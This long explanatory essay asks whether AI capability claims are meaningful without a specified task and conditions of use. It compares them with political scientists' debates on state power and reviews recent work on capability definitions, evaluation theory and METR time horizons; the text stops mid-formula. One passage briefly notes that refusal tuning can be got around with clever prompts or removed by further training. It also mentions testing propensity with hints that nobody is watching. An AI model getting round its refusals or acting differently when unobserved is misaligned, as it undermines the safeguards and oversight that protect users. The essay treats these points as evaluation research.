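# Can AI capability be estimated without specifying the task and the conditions of use?

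## What is being asked, and where does the question come from?

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model can do something, such as write software, summarise a contract or help a person plan an attack. Developers make these claims when they release a model. Customers rely on them when they buy access, and governments rely on them when they decide which models need safeguards. The evidence is usually a test score. People disagree about whether such a claim has a definite meaning without specifying the tasks and the conditions of use. Scholars of international politics have argued over a similar question since the 1950s, namely whether a state can be powerful in general or only powerful at getting certain others to do certain things.

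A case from September 2026 shows the difficulty. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model had two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out alone. Buntz (2026) reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The network was the same both times, but the software that carried its notes and reasoning from one move to the next was different. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher score. ARC Prize, which runs the test, treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies and reports both in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

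Which of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores is its capability? One could choose 99.9%, because a system can do whatever it has done, or 62.7%, because in that run Astra had the same plain equipment as its rivals. One could also say that "Astra's capability at ARC-AGI-3" is too incomplete a description to put a number on. ARC Prize comes close to this third view. It describes the two runs as answers to separate questions, one about how models compare under a minimal shared interface, the other about how well a model does with its own developer's memory features.

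### One fault, many questions

An everyday task, fixing a bug in an online shop, helps distinguish the terms. Customers who enter a discount code, go back a page and return to the checkout get the discount twice. The owner asks whether a certain AI model can fix the bug.

Strictly speaking, the model is the trained network, identified by its architecture and its parameters (the numerical values set by training). On its own, it turns one text into another. It cannot open the shop's files or run the checkout. It may write a correct repair if the owner pastes in the relevant code, but if the owner only describes the symptom, any repair depends on a guess about code the model has not been given.

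The model runs inside a harness, which some researchers call a scaffold: the prompts, the tools for reading files and running programs, the memory, the loop that feeds each result back to the model, and the rule for trying again. A harness with a search tool lets the model find the checkout code. A harness that discards the model's reasoning after every step forces it to work out the shop again each time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces a poor test result to a harness that did this, and concludes that such tests rarely measure a model in isolation. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because the poor result was its own model's, but its staff did change the settings and run the test's games again.

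A system is the model together with the harness, settings and safeguards with which somebody tests or deploys it. Suppose the company hosting the shop blocks AI tools from editing code that handles payments. The system can no longer repair the discount fault, although the model's parameters have not changed. Testers always test a system, even if the harness is minimal, so "the model's score" is shorthand for the score of some system that contains the model.

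A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For example, a benchmark might contain 500 faults from public software projects, each with automatic checks that the repaired program must pass. A system that repairs 350 of them scores 70%. That score is evidence that the system can repair the shop's discount fault only to the extent that the fault resembles those 500, and only if the shop's owner runs the system roughly as the testers did.

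A score also depends on elicitation and budget. Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance, for example by rewording the prompt or writing better tools. If they made little effort, a low score may reflect the testing more than the model. The budget is what the system may use on a task, in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), attempts, time or money. A larger budget can raise the score a lot. Suppose that a single attempt at the discount fault succeeds with probability 0.2, that attempts are independent, and that the shop's checks always recognise a correct repair. The probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. Independence is a generous assumption, because a model that misreads the code once may well misread it again. But even with a much smaller gain, the correct answer to the owner's question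 would depend on the budget.

The owner has still not said what would count as a repair. A task frame states which tasks a claim is about, how the tester picks examples of them and what counts as success. The task frame could be "this one fault" or "a random draw from last year's fault reports". Success might mean that the automatic checks pass, that the shop's programmer accepts the change, or that no customer gets a double discount for a month. The deployment contingencies are the conditions of use: the users, tools, budget, safeguards, environment and any opponents. An owner who cannot read code will miss a bad repair that a programmer would catch. A fraudster who has been exploiting the double discount will look for another fault to exploit.

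In ordinary conversation, much of the task and conditions can go unstated because people already know them. When the owner asks the question, everyone in the room knows which shop and which fault are meant, so "yes, it can" is a good answer. It becomes misleading when a sales brochure or a risk assessment repeats it as "the model can repair software", without the shop or the fault.

### The Sprouts' policy-contingency framework

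Estimates of state power had the same problem on a larger scale. Eighteenth-century writers assumed that they could measure a state's power by its population, territory, wealth, armies and navies. In the handbook chapter *Power and International Relations*, the political scientist David Baldwin finds that this assumption persisted in the "elements of national power" of twentieth-century textbooks and in theories of the balance of power, which assume that one can add up the elements and compare the totals.

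Harold and Margaret Sprout, of Princeton University, favoured that approach in their early work and later repudiated it. In a series of writings from 1956 to 1971, among them *Environmental factors in the study of international politics* (1957) and *The ecological perspective on human affairs* (1965), they argued that one can estimate a state's capabilities only within a "policy-contingency framework", a set of assumptions about who tries to get whom to do what, when, where and by what means. In their view, a count of a country's tanks bears on its power only once somebody specifies what the country would attempt with them, against which adversaries and with which allies.

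The Sprouts brought into their own field a wider change in how social scientists defined power. Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan's *Power and Society* (1950), and the work of Robert Dahl after it, treated power as a kind of causation, in which A has power over B when A gets B to do something that B would not otherwise do. This relation has a scope (the part of B's behaviour that A affects), a domain (the range of others whom A can affect), a weight (the probability that A succeeds), and costs for both sides. It also depends on what B wants, since threats, as Baldwin remarks, do not work very well on masochists. Power is therefore a relation between A and B rather than something A owns, as it owns territory.

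### Why strong states lose to weak ones

In 1979, Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* applied the Sprouts' idea to the question of why predictions about power kept failing. The United States, commonly considered the strongest state in the world, had failed in Vietnam against an enemy that seemed much weaker. Arab oil producers had defied Washington, and tiny Israel had a remarkable influence on American policy. Baldwin called this pattern the paradox of unrealized power and compared two rival explanations for it.

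According to the conversion explanation, the strong state had the power but failed to turn it into results because its leaders lacked skill, will or luck. According to the explanation that Baldwin takes from the Sprouts, the analyst was mistaken in assuming that resources suited to one kind of purpose would suit another. Baldwin describes the loser as someone who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". His military example is the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship that North Korea captured in 1968. Aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs may help a state to deter a nuclear attack and still be useless for rescuing a ship at short notice, when the crews have no time to replace the bombs with conventional ones.

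To choose between the explanations, Baldwin asks what makes something a power resource. The usual definition is a means by which one actor can influence another, and almost anything fits that description in some situation. A pleasant smile may be enough to get the boss's attention, but getting a raise may take a threat to quit. Oil and uranium were not power resources until people had a use for them. An analyst who lists a state's resources therefore assumes some purpose for them, whether or not the analyst writes it down. Even potential power implies a purpose, though it can be a hypothetical one, in a scenario the analyst postulates, rather than one the state actually has.

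Baldwin thinks that specifying a purpose makes an inventory of resources more useful for prediction. He gives the example of an architect with a stock of raw materials. It is easier to judge whether the stock is adequate after finding out whether the architect plans a birdhouse or a cathedral. The example shows only that nobody can judge whether there is enough timber without knowing the plans, since the timber's volume and weight don't depend on them.

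How much it matters to leave out the purpose depends on fungibility, which is how easily a resource useful for one purpose can serve others. The same euro buys a meal, a haircut or a book, so people can call a sum large without asking what it is for. The owner of an oil field can easily exchange it for a factory, but a state with the means to deter a nuclear attack cannot exchange them for the leadership of the Third World. Baldwin allows that some political resources are more fungible than others. Money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises serve many purposes, while two-headed goats and hula hoops serve hardly any. But he holds that no political resource comes near the fungibility of money. The abstract of *Power Analysis and World Politics* presents the lack of a common measure as a constraint analysts have to accept, rather than a problem of method they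 might one day solve.

How much power a state has is a separate matter from how fungible that power is. Some scholars have proposed that power becomes more fungible as a state acquires more of it. In the handbook chapter, Baldwin replies that rich people can buy more things, but their dollars are no more fungible than a poor person's. Similarly, a state with ten times the resources can do more, but it may still need a different resource for each thing it does.

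Baldwin points out that an asset in one situation can be a liability in another. The conversion explanation might survive with a caveat if an ill-suited resource were only worth somewhat less, but it can also do harm. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be certain to lose. Possessing nuclear weapons hinders a country that wants one of its citizens to become Secretary-General of the United Nations. Baldwin also draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling to argue that weapons fit for a first strike can weaken a state's ability to deter. Similarly, in software, a readiness to rewrite large parts of a program may be just what a prototype needs but is a hazard in the shop's checkout.

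For the same reason, Baldwin opposes worst-case planning, the doctrine that a state should prepare for the gravest threat and will then be able to handle lesser ones. Money saved for a catastrophe will also pay a small bill, but political resources built up for the worst case may not help with lesser problems. A state that has stored food for a seven-year famine may find it harder to refuse food aid to poor countries, and one that has armed itself to dominate the world may have trouble winning goodwill.

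### Skill, will and the burden of proof

Baldwin mainly objects that the conversion explanation can excuse any estimate. However badly analysts have misjudged a state's resources, they can blame the failure on unskilled or uncommitted leaders. He imagines someone who cannot understand how a country with so many two-headed goats and so much smog could have lost World War III, and who concludes that its leaders lacked skill or commitment. He suggests that people reason the same way when they are baffled that a country with so many nuclear weapons and soldiers failed in Vietnam. If skill and commitment matter, they should be included in the estimate, as part of the probability of success. He also objects that talk of skill focuses attention on whoever makes a threat, when the reason it failed may lie with whoever receives it.

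People can make a similar excuse in AI testing. Suppose an analyst predicts from a high benchmark score that a system will repair the shop's checkout, and it fails. The analyst can say that the system had the capability but the owner's prompts were poor. Sometimes this will be true, because elicitation affects performance. But if the analyst can explain away every failure this way, nobody can use the capability claim to predict anything. Baldwin's remedy would be to state beforehand whose prompts the estimate assumes and how much effort goes into them.

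Leaders do differ in skill, and people do lose with good cards, so the analyst is not always to blame. Baldwin offers low fungibility only as a working assumption for the following decade, which analysts should modify as evidence against it comes in. He wants to shift the burden of proof. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye shared his doubts about fungible power, yet they took it as the basic hypothesis and looked for exceptions. Baldwin would start by assuming that resources work only in particular situations, and ask others to demonstrate wider uses. He took this position partly because he saw a tendency among his colleagues to exaggerate fungibility, and hardly any analysis that exaggerated the importance of context.

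### Are there too many contingencies?

An obvious objection is that there is no limit to the number of frameworks. Two hundred states, each with a hundred possible aims towards every other, make about four million cases, even if the time, place and means stay fixed.

In *Toward a Politics of the Planet Earth* (1971), in a passage that Baldwin quotes, the Sprouts conceded that estimating the capabilities of every state in every imaginable contingency would involve millions of combinations, and that no government could carry out the research. They argued that nobody needs it, because analysts can exclude contingencies too remote to deserve attention, such as a military confrontation between Canada and the United States. This leaves a core of contingencies that seem likely to set the main patterns of international politics, and in which the relative capabilities of the states are not self-evident.

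Frameworks can also be narrow or broad. Jack Nagel, another theorist of power as causation, observed that the class of outcomes may contain a few similar members or many diverse ones, depending on the analyst's purpose. The shop's owner might ask about the discount fault, all checkout faults, or every fault that the shop's programmers dealt with last year. The last question is broad, but it still has a framework.

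The weakness in this reply is that somebody must judge which contingencies are likely, and that judgement is itself a forecast. If an analyst leaves out the contingency that then occurs, the estimate won't apply to it, however careful it was. This danger may be greater with AI, since users keep finding new purposes for the same model and the hard core can change within months.

### A weak form and a strong form

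In AI, the "who" of the Sprouts' framework becomes a system, and the "what" becomes the task frame. The time, place, means and opponents become the deployment contingencies. For his own purposes, Baldwin treats a statement of scope and domain as roughly equivalent to the whole framework, which leaves out the means. Leaving them out is risky in AI, because Astra's two scores come from conditions that differ only in the means.

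Baldwin's writings contain two claims about frameworks, one much bolder than the other. The architect illustrates the weak form. Applied to AI, it holds that an estimate of what a model can do will be inaccurate, or at least less accurate than it could have been, if it leaves out the task frame and the deployment contingencies. How strongly this claim applies depends on fungibility, meaning how far skill at one task carries over to others. In *Inter-nation influence revisited* (1971), Baldwin explained why social scientists seldom specify what money can buy, while students of politics must specify what power can do. Purchasing power is general in scope, whereas Dahl, Lasswell and Kaplan believed that political power was likely to be specialised. If skill at one task carried over to other tasks as readily as money can be moved between purchases, a score on any decent sample would serve most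 purposes, and leaving out the frame would matter little. People can measure how far the skills of AI systems carry over.

The strong form holds that a capability claim has no meaning, and so cannot be accurate, unless its frame is stated or understood. According to Baldwin's 1971 article, Dahl, as well as Lasswell and Kaplan, regarded claims about A's power over B as "virtually meaningless" if they omitted the scope, and the Sprouts took a similar position. Baldwin himself writes in the handbook chapter that discussing the capabilities of states in general is like discussing what makes a good hand of cards without saying which game the players have in mind. Estimating Guatemala's potential power requires knowing whether the issue is a border dispute with El Salvador or a trade agreement with the United States.

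Nagel supplied the best argument for the strong form. He wrote that "X has power" may seem sensible, but if power is causation, it means "X causes", which is nonsense until somebody names an effect. In the same way, "the model can" is not a claim until somebody says what the model can do. But this argument only requires naming an effect. "The model can repair software" names one, though vaguely, and the logic of causation doesn't also require a budget, a harness or a type of user. Baldwin concedes something similar about states. He writes that there is no single right answer about which dimensions a meaningful claim must specify, though the causal concept implies a minimum of scope and domain. A defender of the strong form has to show that for AI the minimum also includes the conditions of use.

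Baldwin does not hold very firmly to the view that such statements are meaningless. Shortly after the remark about Guatemala's border, he allows that one could generalise about that country's potential power without reference to its goals or anyone else's, and says only that it is not clear why one would want to. His objection there is that such generalisations are pointless, since one could not make them at all if they had no meaning.

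The weak and strong forms also require different evidence. Large differences between a model's scores under different harnesses, tasks and users would directly support the weak form, and small differences would count against it. Neither result would settle the strong form, because someone who thinks of capability as a property of the network can treat varying scores as imperfect measurements of one quantity. On that view, Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are both evidence about its underlying capability. If the strong form is right, there is no such underlying quantity, and anyone asking how capable Astra is has to specify the conditions.

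## Is a capability a property of the model alone?

If a capability belongs to the network, Astra had the same ability in both runs and the plainer software hid part of it, as a broken piano hides a pianist's skill. Philosophers have long studied this kind of claim, because people also have abilities they are not using. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw on that work to define ability for AI models. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". Philosophers call this a conditional analysis, and versions for humans go back at least to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century.

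### The conditional analysis

Every term in the rough definition needs to be made more precise, starting with X. Harding and Sharadin use the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. To find out, somebody has to choose some vases and decide what counts as a right answer. Harding and Sharadin call this choice an operationalisation of the ability. It produces queries (here, the individual vases) and a success condition for each one. Their formal definition applies only after somebody has fixed the operationalisation, which serves much the same purpose as a task frame.

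A poor choice makes the results worthless as evidence. If Kevin sees only vases from the Yuan dynasty, his success is evidence about Ming forgeries only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the property that its users say it measures. A good test should look like a sensible match for the ability (face validity), agree with other tests of it (convergent validity) and differ enough from tests of other abilities (divergent validity). Harding and Sharadin add ecological validity, which is how closely the test resembles the conditions in which people will rely on the ability. They think AI researchers neglect it. A test's validity therefore depends on its use. For example, a set of mixed film reviews may be a valid test of whether a model can tell praise from complaint on a general film site, but a poor one for a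 site that mostly covers romantic comedies.

Some AI benchmarks do badly by these standards. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a design feature, such as task structure or score format, correlated more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Some benchmarks also produced model rankings that were closer to those from benchmarks for a different concept than to those from benchmarks for the same one. These correlations are a good reason to distrust such a benchmark's label, though they don't show what it measures instead.

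Harding and Sharadin use "model" to mean the bare network, a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token that might come next. Everything else belongs to the background conditions, like the lighting in the room where Kevin inspects the vases. That includes the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the procedure for picking a token from the scores, the prompt, and the rest of the harness. They draw the line there because researchers vary all these things and still speak of the same model. Researchers vary even the tokenizer, although developers train a model with one particular tokenizer, and changing it has raised models' scores on several tests, including an early ancestor of ARC-AGI-3.

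Harding and Sharadin generalise this into a rule that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations of a model may as well count as part of it. By the same rule, they would say that a sufficiently elaborate harness creates a new model. They admit that the model's boundary is largely a convention, and that evaluators should draw it wherever it is most useful. So even if capability is a fact about the model alone, people partly decide what counts as "the model alone".

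The word "reliably" rules out luck. A program that picked tokens at random would have some chance of producing any answer a model has ever given, but nobody would say it can do algebra. The reliability required depends on the ability. A calculator must be right more than nine times in ten to be useful, whereas a developer may worry about a model that produces hate speech even once.

Kevin keeps his ability when somebody dims the lights. Linguists and psychologists call the ability itself competence and its display on an occasion performance, and Harding and Sharadin want a definition that keeps the two apart. They reject one obvious definition, which they think most AI researchers tacitly hold, that a model can do X if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. Their objection is that this definition counts coincidental successes. For example, if a user tells a model to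 output 57 whatever the question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

Real tests have gone wrong in the same way. Harding and Sharadin cite 2019 work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT's answers largely matched what a few crude rules would give, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples designed to make those rules fail. In another case, GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known dataset of causes and effects.

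### What "trying" means

To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin add the condition about trying. They say a model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. They do not claim that the model has a will. Their main test is behavioural. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters for X, and stay the same when the change does not matter. If a model is adding, then replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, and replacing "plus" with a plus sign should not. The model told to output 57 fails this test. A model can try to add, by this test, and still get the sum wrong.

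To test for an ability on this account, the evaluator fixes an operationalisation, generates many queries, runs them under several sets of background conditions, and discards every output that fails the test for trying. The model has the ability if it reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions, and lacks it otherwise.

Discarding outputs is risky, because "the model wasn't trying" could excuse any failure, as lack of skill did for Baldwin's analysts. To guard against this, Harding and Sharadin require the evaluator to choose how to test whether the model is trying before seeing the results. They also warn that if the model tries on only a narrow range of queries, its success on those is weak evidence of capability. They concede that the behavioural test sometimes cannot work. In translation, almost any change to the text is relevant, which leaves nothing to hold constant.

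The distinction explains some things that a plain success rate does not. Developers often fine-tune a model on people's ratings of its answers so that it refuses harmful requests. Users can often get around the refusals with a clever prompt, and a little further training can remove them. Harding and Sharadin conclude that such tuning mostly changes how often the model tries, and leaves intact what it would achieve if it tried. By contrast, a prompt that makes the model write out its reasoning raises its chance of success when it tries.

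Harding and Sharadin's definition does not handle one case well, in which the tuning works perfectly and no prompt could make the model attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the tuning had removed the ability. Philosophers discuss a similar human case, in which someone would dance well if she tried but cannot bring herself to try. The available repair is to require that some action leading to X is practically open to the model. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how open an action is by the probability of the outputs that would carry it out. But that probability depends on the input and the background conditions, so the repair brings the conditions of use back into the definition.

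The conditional analysis favours the 99.9% figure for Astra, provided that its moves pass the test for trying and the adapter did not supply the solutions. Harding and Sharadin would also reject the idea that a fair comparison gives every model the same equipment, just as giving the same spectacles to a short-sighted and a long-sighted exam candidate would not treat them equally. Because models do badly for different reasons, Harding and Sharadin recommend finding the conditions in which each model does best, as long as those conditions can occur in the use that the evaluator cares about. ARC Prize still has a good reason for its rule, because a buyer may have only the plain equipment. But that is a reason to care about performance in stated conditions, not ability in Harding and Sharadin's sense.

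### On this occasion, and in whose hands?

"Jian can hit a home run" may be true while "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is false. The first sentence ascribes a general ability and the second an ability on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin analyse the general kind and use it to explain what a model can do in a particular deployment. For instance, when the discount shop's host blocks edits to payment code, the model keeps its general ability to repair the checkout, but the block "masks" that ability, to use the philosophers' term.

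Kevin may also have no general ability to detect forgeries but have memorised every vase that one auctioneer will ever sell. He can then check that auctioneer's vases perfectly. An employer who asked only about the general ability would be wrong to turn him away. Neither kind of ability implies the other, and the word "can" is used for both.

What a model can do also differs from what people can do with it. A model might be unable to write malware on its own, even though inexperienced programmers can write malware with it by supplying the steps it gets wrong. Harding and Sharadin leave claims about users for another paper, but a person asking about a model's capability is often interested in those claims, as the shop's owner is.

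Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2024) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, distinguish three kinds of capability in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. The distinctions depend on a system's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has for influencing the world, such as an internet connection. Contextual capabilities are what the system could do right now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its current position. Absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.

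Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a chatbot in cold storage, which has the absolute capability to chat but no contextual or reachable capability to do so until somebody loads it onto a computer. In another example, GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers, which would put such sums outside its contextual capabilities. If it can browse the web, it can find a calculator, and the sums become reachable. On their account, connecting a system to the internet expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged. They conclude that auditors should examine a system again whenever a developer proposes to give it more affordances, even if nobody has retrained it.

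Absolute capability still requires a decision about the conditions of use, although it looks like the fact about the system alone that opponents of the strong form want. Its definition allows "any hypothetical set of affordances", so GPT-4's absolute capabilities have to include six-digit addition, which it could do with a calculator. A system's absolute capabilities also have to include anything else it could get done by forwarding the request to a better tool, even a better model. An auditor has to say which affordances count to keep the list from growing to include almost everything.

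The idea also has the boundary problem. Sharkey and colleagues count the prompt that a developer puts before every conversation as part of the system, so they would say that adding documentation for hacking software to it may give the system a new capability. Harding and Sharadin would call the same prompt a background condition and say that the model may have had the ability all along. Sharkey and colleagues' framework also treats scaffolding both as part of the system, in which case a new scaffold can change the system's absolute capabilities, and as a source of affordances, in which case it can't. Predicting what the system will do doesn't require settling which description is right, as long as the prompt and scaffold are known.

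### Capability as a curve

So far a capability has been something that a model either has or lacks. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat it as a matter of degree. For them a capability is a disposition, a stable property that consists in what a thing would do under various conditions. A wine glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough. They write a disposition as

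p(v | π, θ),

the probability of a behaviour v, given the context π and the system's own hidden properties θ. To measure it, an evaluator holds the system fixed, varies π and records how often v occurs. The evaluator does not need to know why the system fails, only which features of the context make failure more likely.

Some features of the context make a task harder, and others make the system more or less inclined to do it. Voudouris and colleagues speak of a capability when the probability that the system does the task depends on how demanding the task is, and of a propensity when it depends on incentives, such as a sympathetic reason for a forbidden request or a hint that nobody is watching. This distinction plays roughly the same role as "trying" does for Harding and Sharadin.

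Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the method with an arithmetic example, which they sketch but did not run on a model. The behaviour v is a correct final answer to a problem with several steps. An evaluator might guess that success depends on the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying, all of which can be counted before testing any model. The evaluator then varies these features and estimates how the probability of a correct answer changes. The measurement is the resulting curve, or a summary of it such as the largest number of steps at which the system still nearly always succeeds.

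Two systems with the same average score can have different curves, as an invented example shows. System A gets each step right with probability 0.99, and one wrong step ruins the answer. If the errors are independent, it solves 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of problems with ten steps and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of problems with a hundred. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both, it scores about 63.5%. System B handles any number of steps but misreads the question 36.5% of the time, so it also scores 63.5%. On problems with two hundred steps, A would score about 13% and B would still score 63.5%. Nobody could predict that difference from the benchmark scores alone. According to *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), one benefit of measuring capabilities with curves is that the result does not depend on the mix of questions in the test.

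Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark average to trying to measure the temperature of a cup of tea without a theory of heat. Someone dips in several tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and a hand or two, and notes which of them react. Five of the eight do, so the person reports the tea's temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, so the number gives some information about temperature. But a different set of objects would give a different number, and nobody could use this one to predict how the tea would affect a ninth object.

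Item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams, seems to offer something better, because it weighs questions by their difficulty. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that a system with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b is

exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b)).

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is one half, and when ability is two units higher, it is about 0.88. The method estimates all abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers. Voudouris and colleagues object that "difficult" then means only that many systems failed the question. Two questions can have the same difficulty for unrelated reasons, and knowing a question's difficulty doesn't help someone write a new one that is equally hard. The estimates also shift when the group of tested systems changes, although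 a system's capability can't depend on which other systems were tested.

The last objection is slightly too strong, because an evaluator can estimate the difficulties once from a reference group and then keep them fixed. But the scale still depends on the choice of that group. Voudouris and colleagues do not reject the method itself. Psychologists who study memory use similar models, with a theory that predicts in advance which tasks will be harder. Voudouris and colleagues admit that such theories hardly exist for AI. Their own programme therefore cannot yet produce most of the curves it calls for. For the strong form's purposes, however, it only requires an evaluator to state which features of the context the curve covers.

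### The evaluator's assumptions

Two evaluators with the same answers from the same models can reach different estimates of capability. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that a score is evidence of capability only under some theory of what capability is, and that most evaluators never state theirs. Nearly all of them implicitly rely on classical test theory, in which a score is a true score plus random error, so averaging over many questions removes the error.

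Jo and Wilson doubt that the errors of AI models are random in the required sense. A model's answer can shift systematically with the wording of the question, the sampling settings and the preceding conversation, so they add a term for each to the equation. The evaluator then cannot recover the true score without a further assumption, for instance that the effects of wording cancel out across all the natural ways of asking the question. Benchmark writers usually supply one wording per question, so they cannot check this assumption.

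To show that the choice of theory matters, Jo and Wilson gave seven small open models, with one to seven billion parameters, eight sets of questions, including which of two words has more letters and which of two sentences is sarcastic. They asked each question in twenty wordings and analysed the answers under four theories. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike. But one model from the Qwen family was equally accurate on two tasks, and its estimated ability was lower on one of them because that task's questions were easier.

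The remaining two theories both describe a model by a list of skills, but they produced different estimates of social reasoning from the same answers. One could explain poor film recommendations only by a lack of social skill. The other attributed part of the failure to a lack of knowledge about the world, so its estimates of the models' social reasoning were markedly higher. An evaluator who reported either estimate as "the model's social reasoning" would be leaving out that it also depends on which skills the theory assumes each task needs.

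Wording also affected accuracy. Models' scores on a benchmark's original wording differed from their averages over the new wordings by up to 15 percentage points, with some models scoring higher on the original and others lower. On questions about causation, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than a larger one with the original wording but lower with the new ones. In a quick trial with GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it, the gaps were mostly smaller, between 0 and 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions. All these models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording. The argument about theories would still hold if they were, since it concerns how to interpret the answers.

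Under Jo and Wilson's assumption about wording, the true score is an average over the natural ways of asking, and what is natural depends on who asks. Tax lawyers and teenagers, for example, word their questions differently. If a model does better with one group's wording, it has a different true score for each group, so the score depends on the users as well as the model.

### How fragile is the glass?

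A glass in a closed cupboard is fragile even though nobody is striking it. The strong form allows the conditions to be understood rather than stated, so it does not quite imply that "this glass is fragile" has no meaning until somebody specifies a force, which would be plainly false. A steel beam will also break under enough force, but nobody calls it fragile. People who call a glass fragile mean that it breaks under the knocks things get in a kitchen, and they can leave this out because everyone understands it.

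People have no shared standard for which conditions to assume when they say an AI model "can" do something. A casual user who says that a model can find a security hole may be thinking of one question in a chat window, while a government tester may mean a thousand attempts with special tools. Both uses are normal English, and the two people can disagree without noticing that they mean different things.

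To say how fragile a glass is, we have to specify how many newtons break it, from what kind of blow, and where. Even ranking glass objects by fragility may require those details. A Prince Rupert's drop, a tear-shaped piece of glass made by letting molten glass fall into cold water, survives a hammer blow to its thick end, but the whole drop explodes if someone snips its thin tail. Whether it is more fragile than a wine glass therefore depends on where the force is applied.

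The best objection is that the glass's composition and shape alone determine how it would respond to every blow, including blows nobody has thought of. Naming a force only picks out one of those responses. A fragile glass stays fragile inside a protective box, as Voudouris and colleagues say. In the same way, a model's architecture and parameters determine how it would respond in every context, whether or not anyone describes that context. Voudouris and colleagues call dispositions intrinsic for this reason, and hold that one can meaningfully compare two systems that have never faced the same test.

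The objection is right that a model has capabilities whether or not anyone has described a task. But those capabilities are the entire curve p(v | π, θ) over every possible context, and no capability claim covers all of it. "The model can repair software" and "the model scores 70%" each cover part of the curve, and a listener has to know which part.

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a capability claim may need to specify little about the conditions of use. They take "the model can do X" to mean that there are some background conditions under which the model would reliably succeed at X if it tried. That claim is true or false even if nobody names the conditions. So the strong form would be mistaken if it required a stated harness and budget behind every meaningful claim. Their definition still requires an operationalisation of X, a standard of reliability and some limit on which conditions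 count.

A program that picks tokens at random will answer every addition problem correctly if it runs in a loop with unlimited attempts and a checker that lets only the right sum through. It also passes the test for trying, because its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. Harding and Sharadin could reply that the loop and the checker have turned it into a new model, but then anyone who says what a model can do has to say where the model ends. Either way, saying that a model "can" do something rules nothing out unless something about the harness or the budget is understood.

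One system can be called better than another without naming a task if its curve lies above the other's in every context. In the arithmetic example, system A does better up to about 45 steps and system B does better beyond that, so "A is better at arithmetic" is true only of the shorter problems. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the size of a gap between two benchmark scores has no fixed meaning, because a small difference in score could reflect a large difference in what matters, or the reverse. It suggests that the ranking of the models should still roughly hold. Whether it does depends on how often the curves of real systems cross when the tasks, software or users change.

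## How much do the choice of tasks and the rule for success matter?

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, draws a curve of roughly this kind for each system it tests. It plots the system's success rate against the time a skilled person needs to do the task. It then reduces the curve to a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6 as an estimate that it can complete tasks that would take a human programmer 12 hours. To rely on that claim, a reader needs to know which tasks and which programmer it refers to, and how often the system succeeds.

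### From stopwatch to curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Rewriting a program that tests trading strategies, with the aim of making it thirty times faster, takes eight hours. METR got most of these times by timing professionals as they did the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is less distorted by one very slow person than an ordinary average. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length instead.

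Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times in a simple harness, and a program marks every attempt. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, METR sets a pass mark. For a group of eight-hour research tasks, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The probability of success on a task of length t is

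1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

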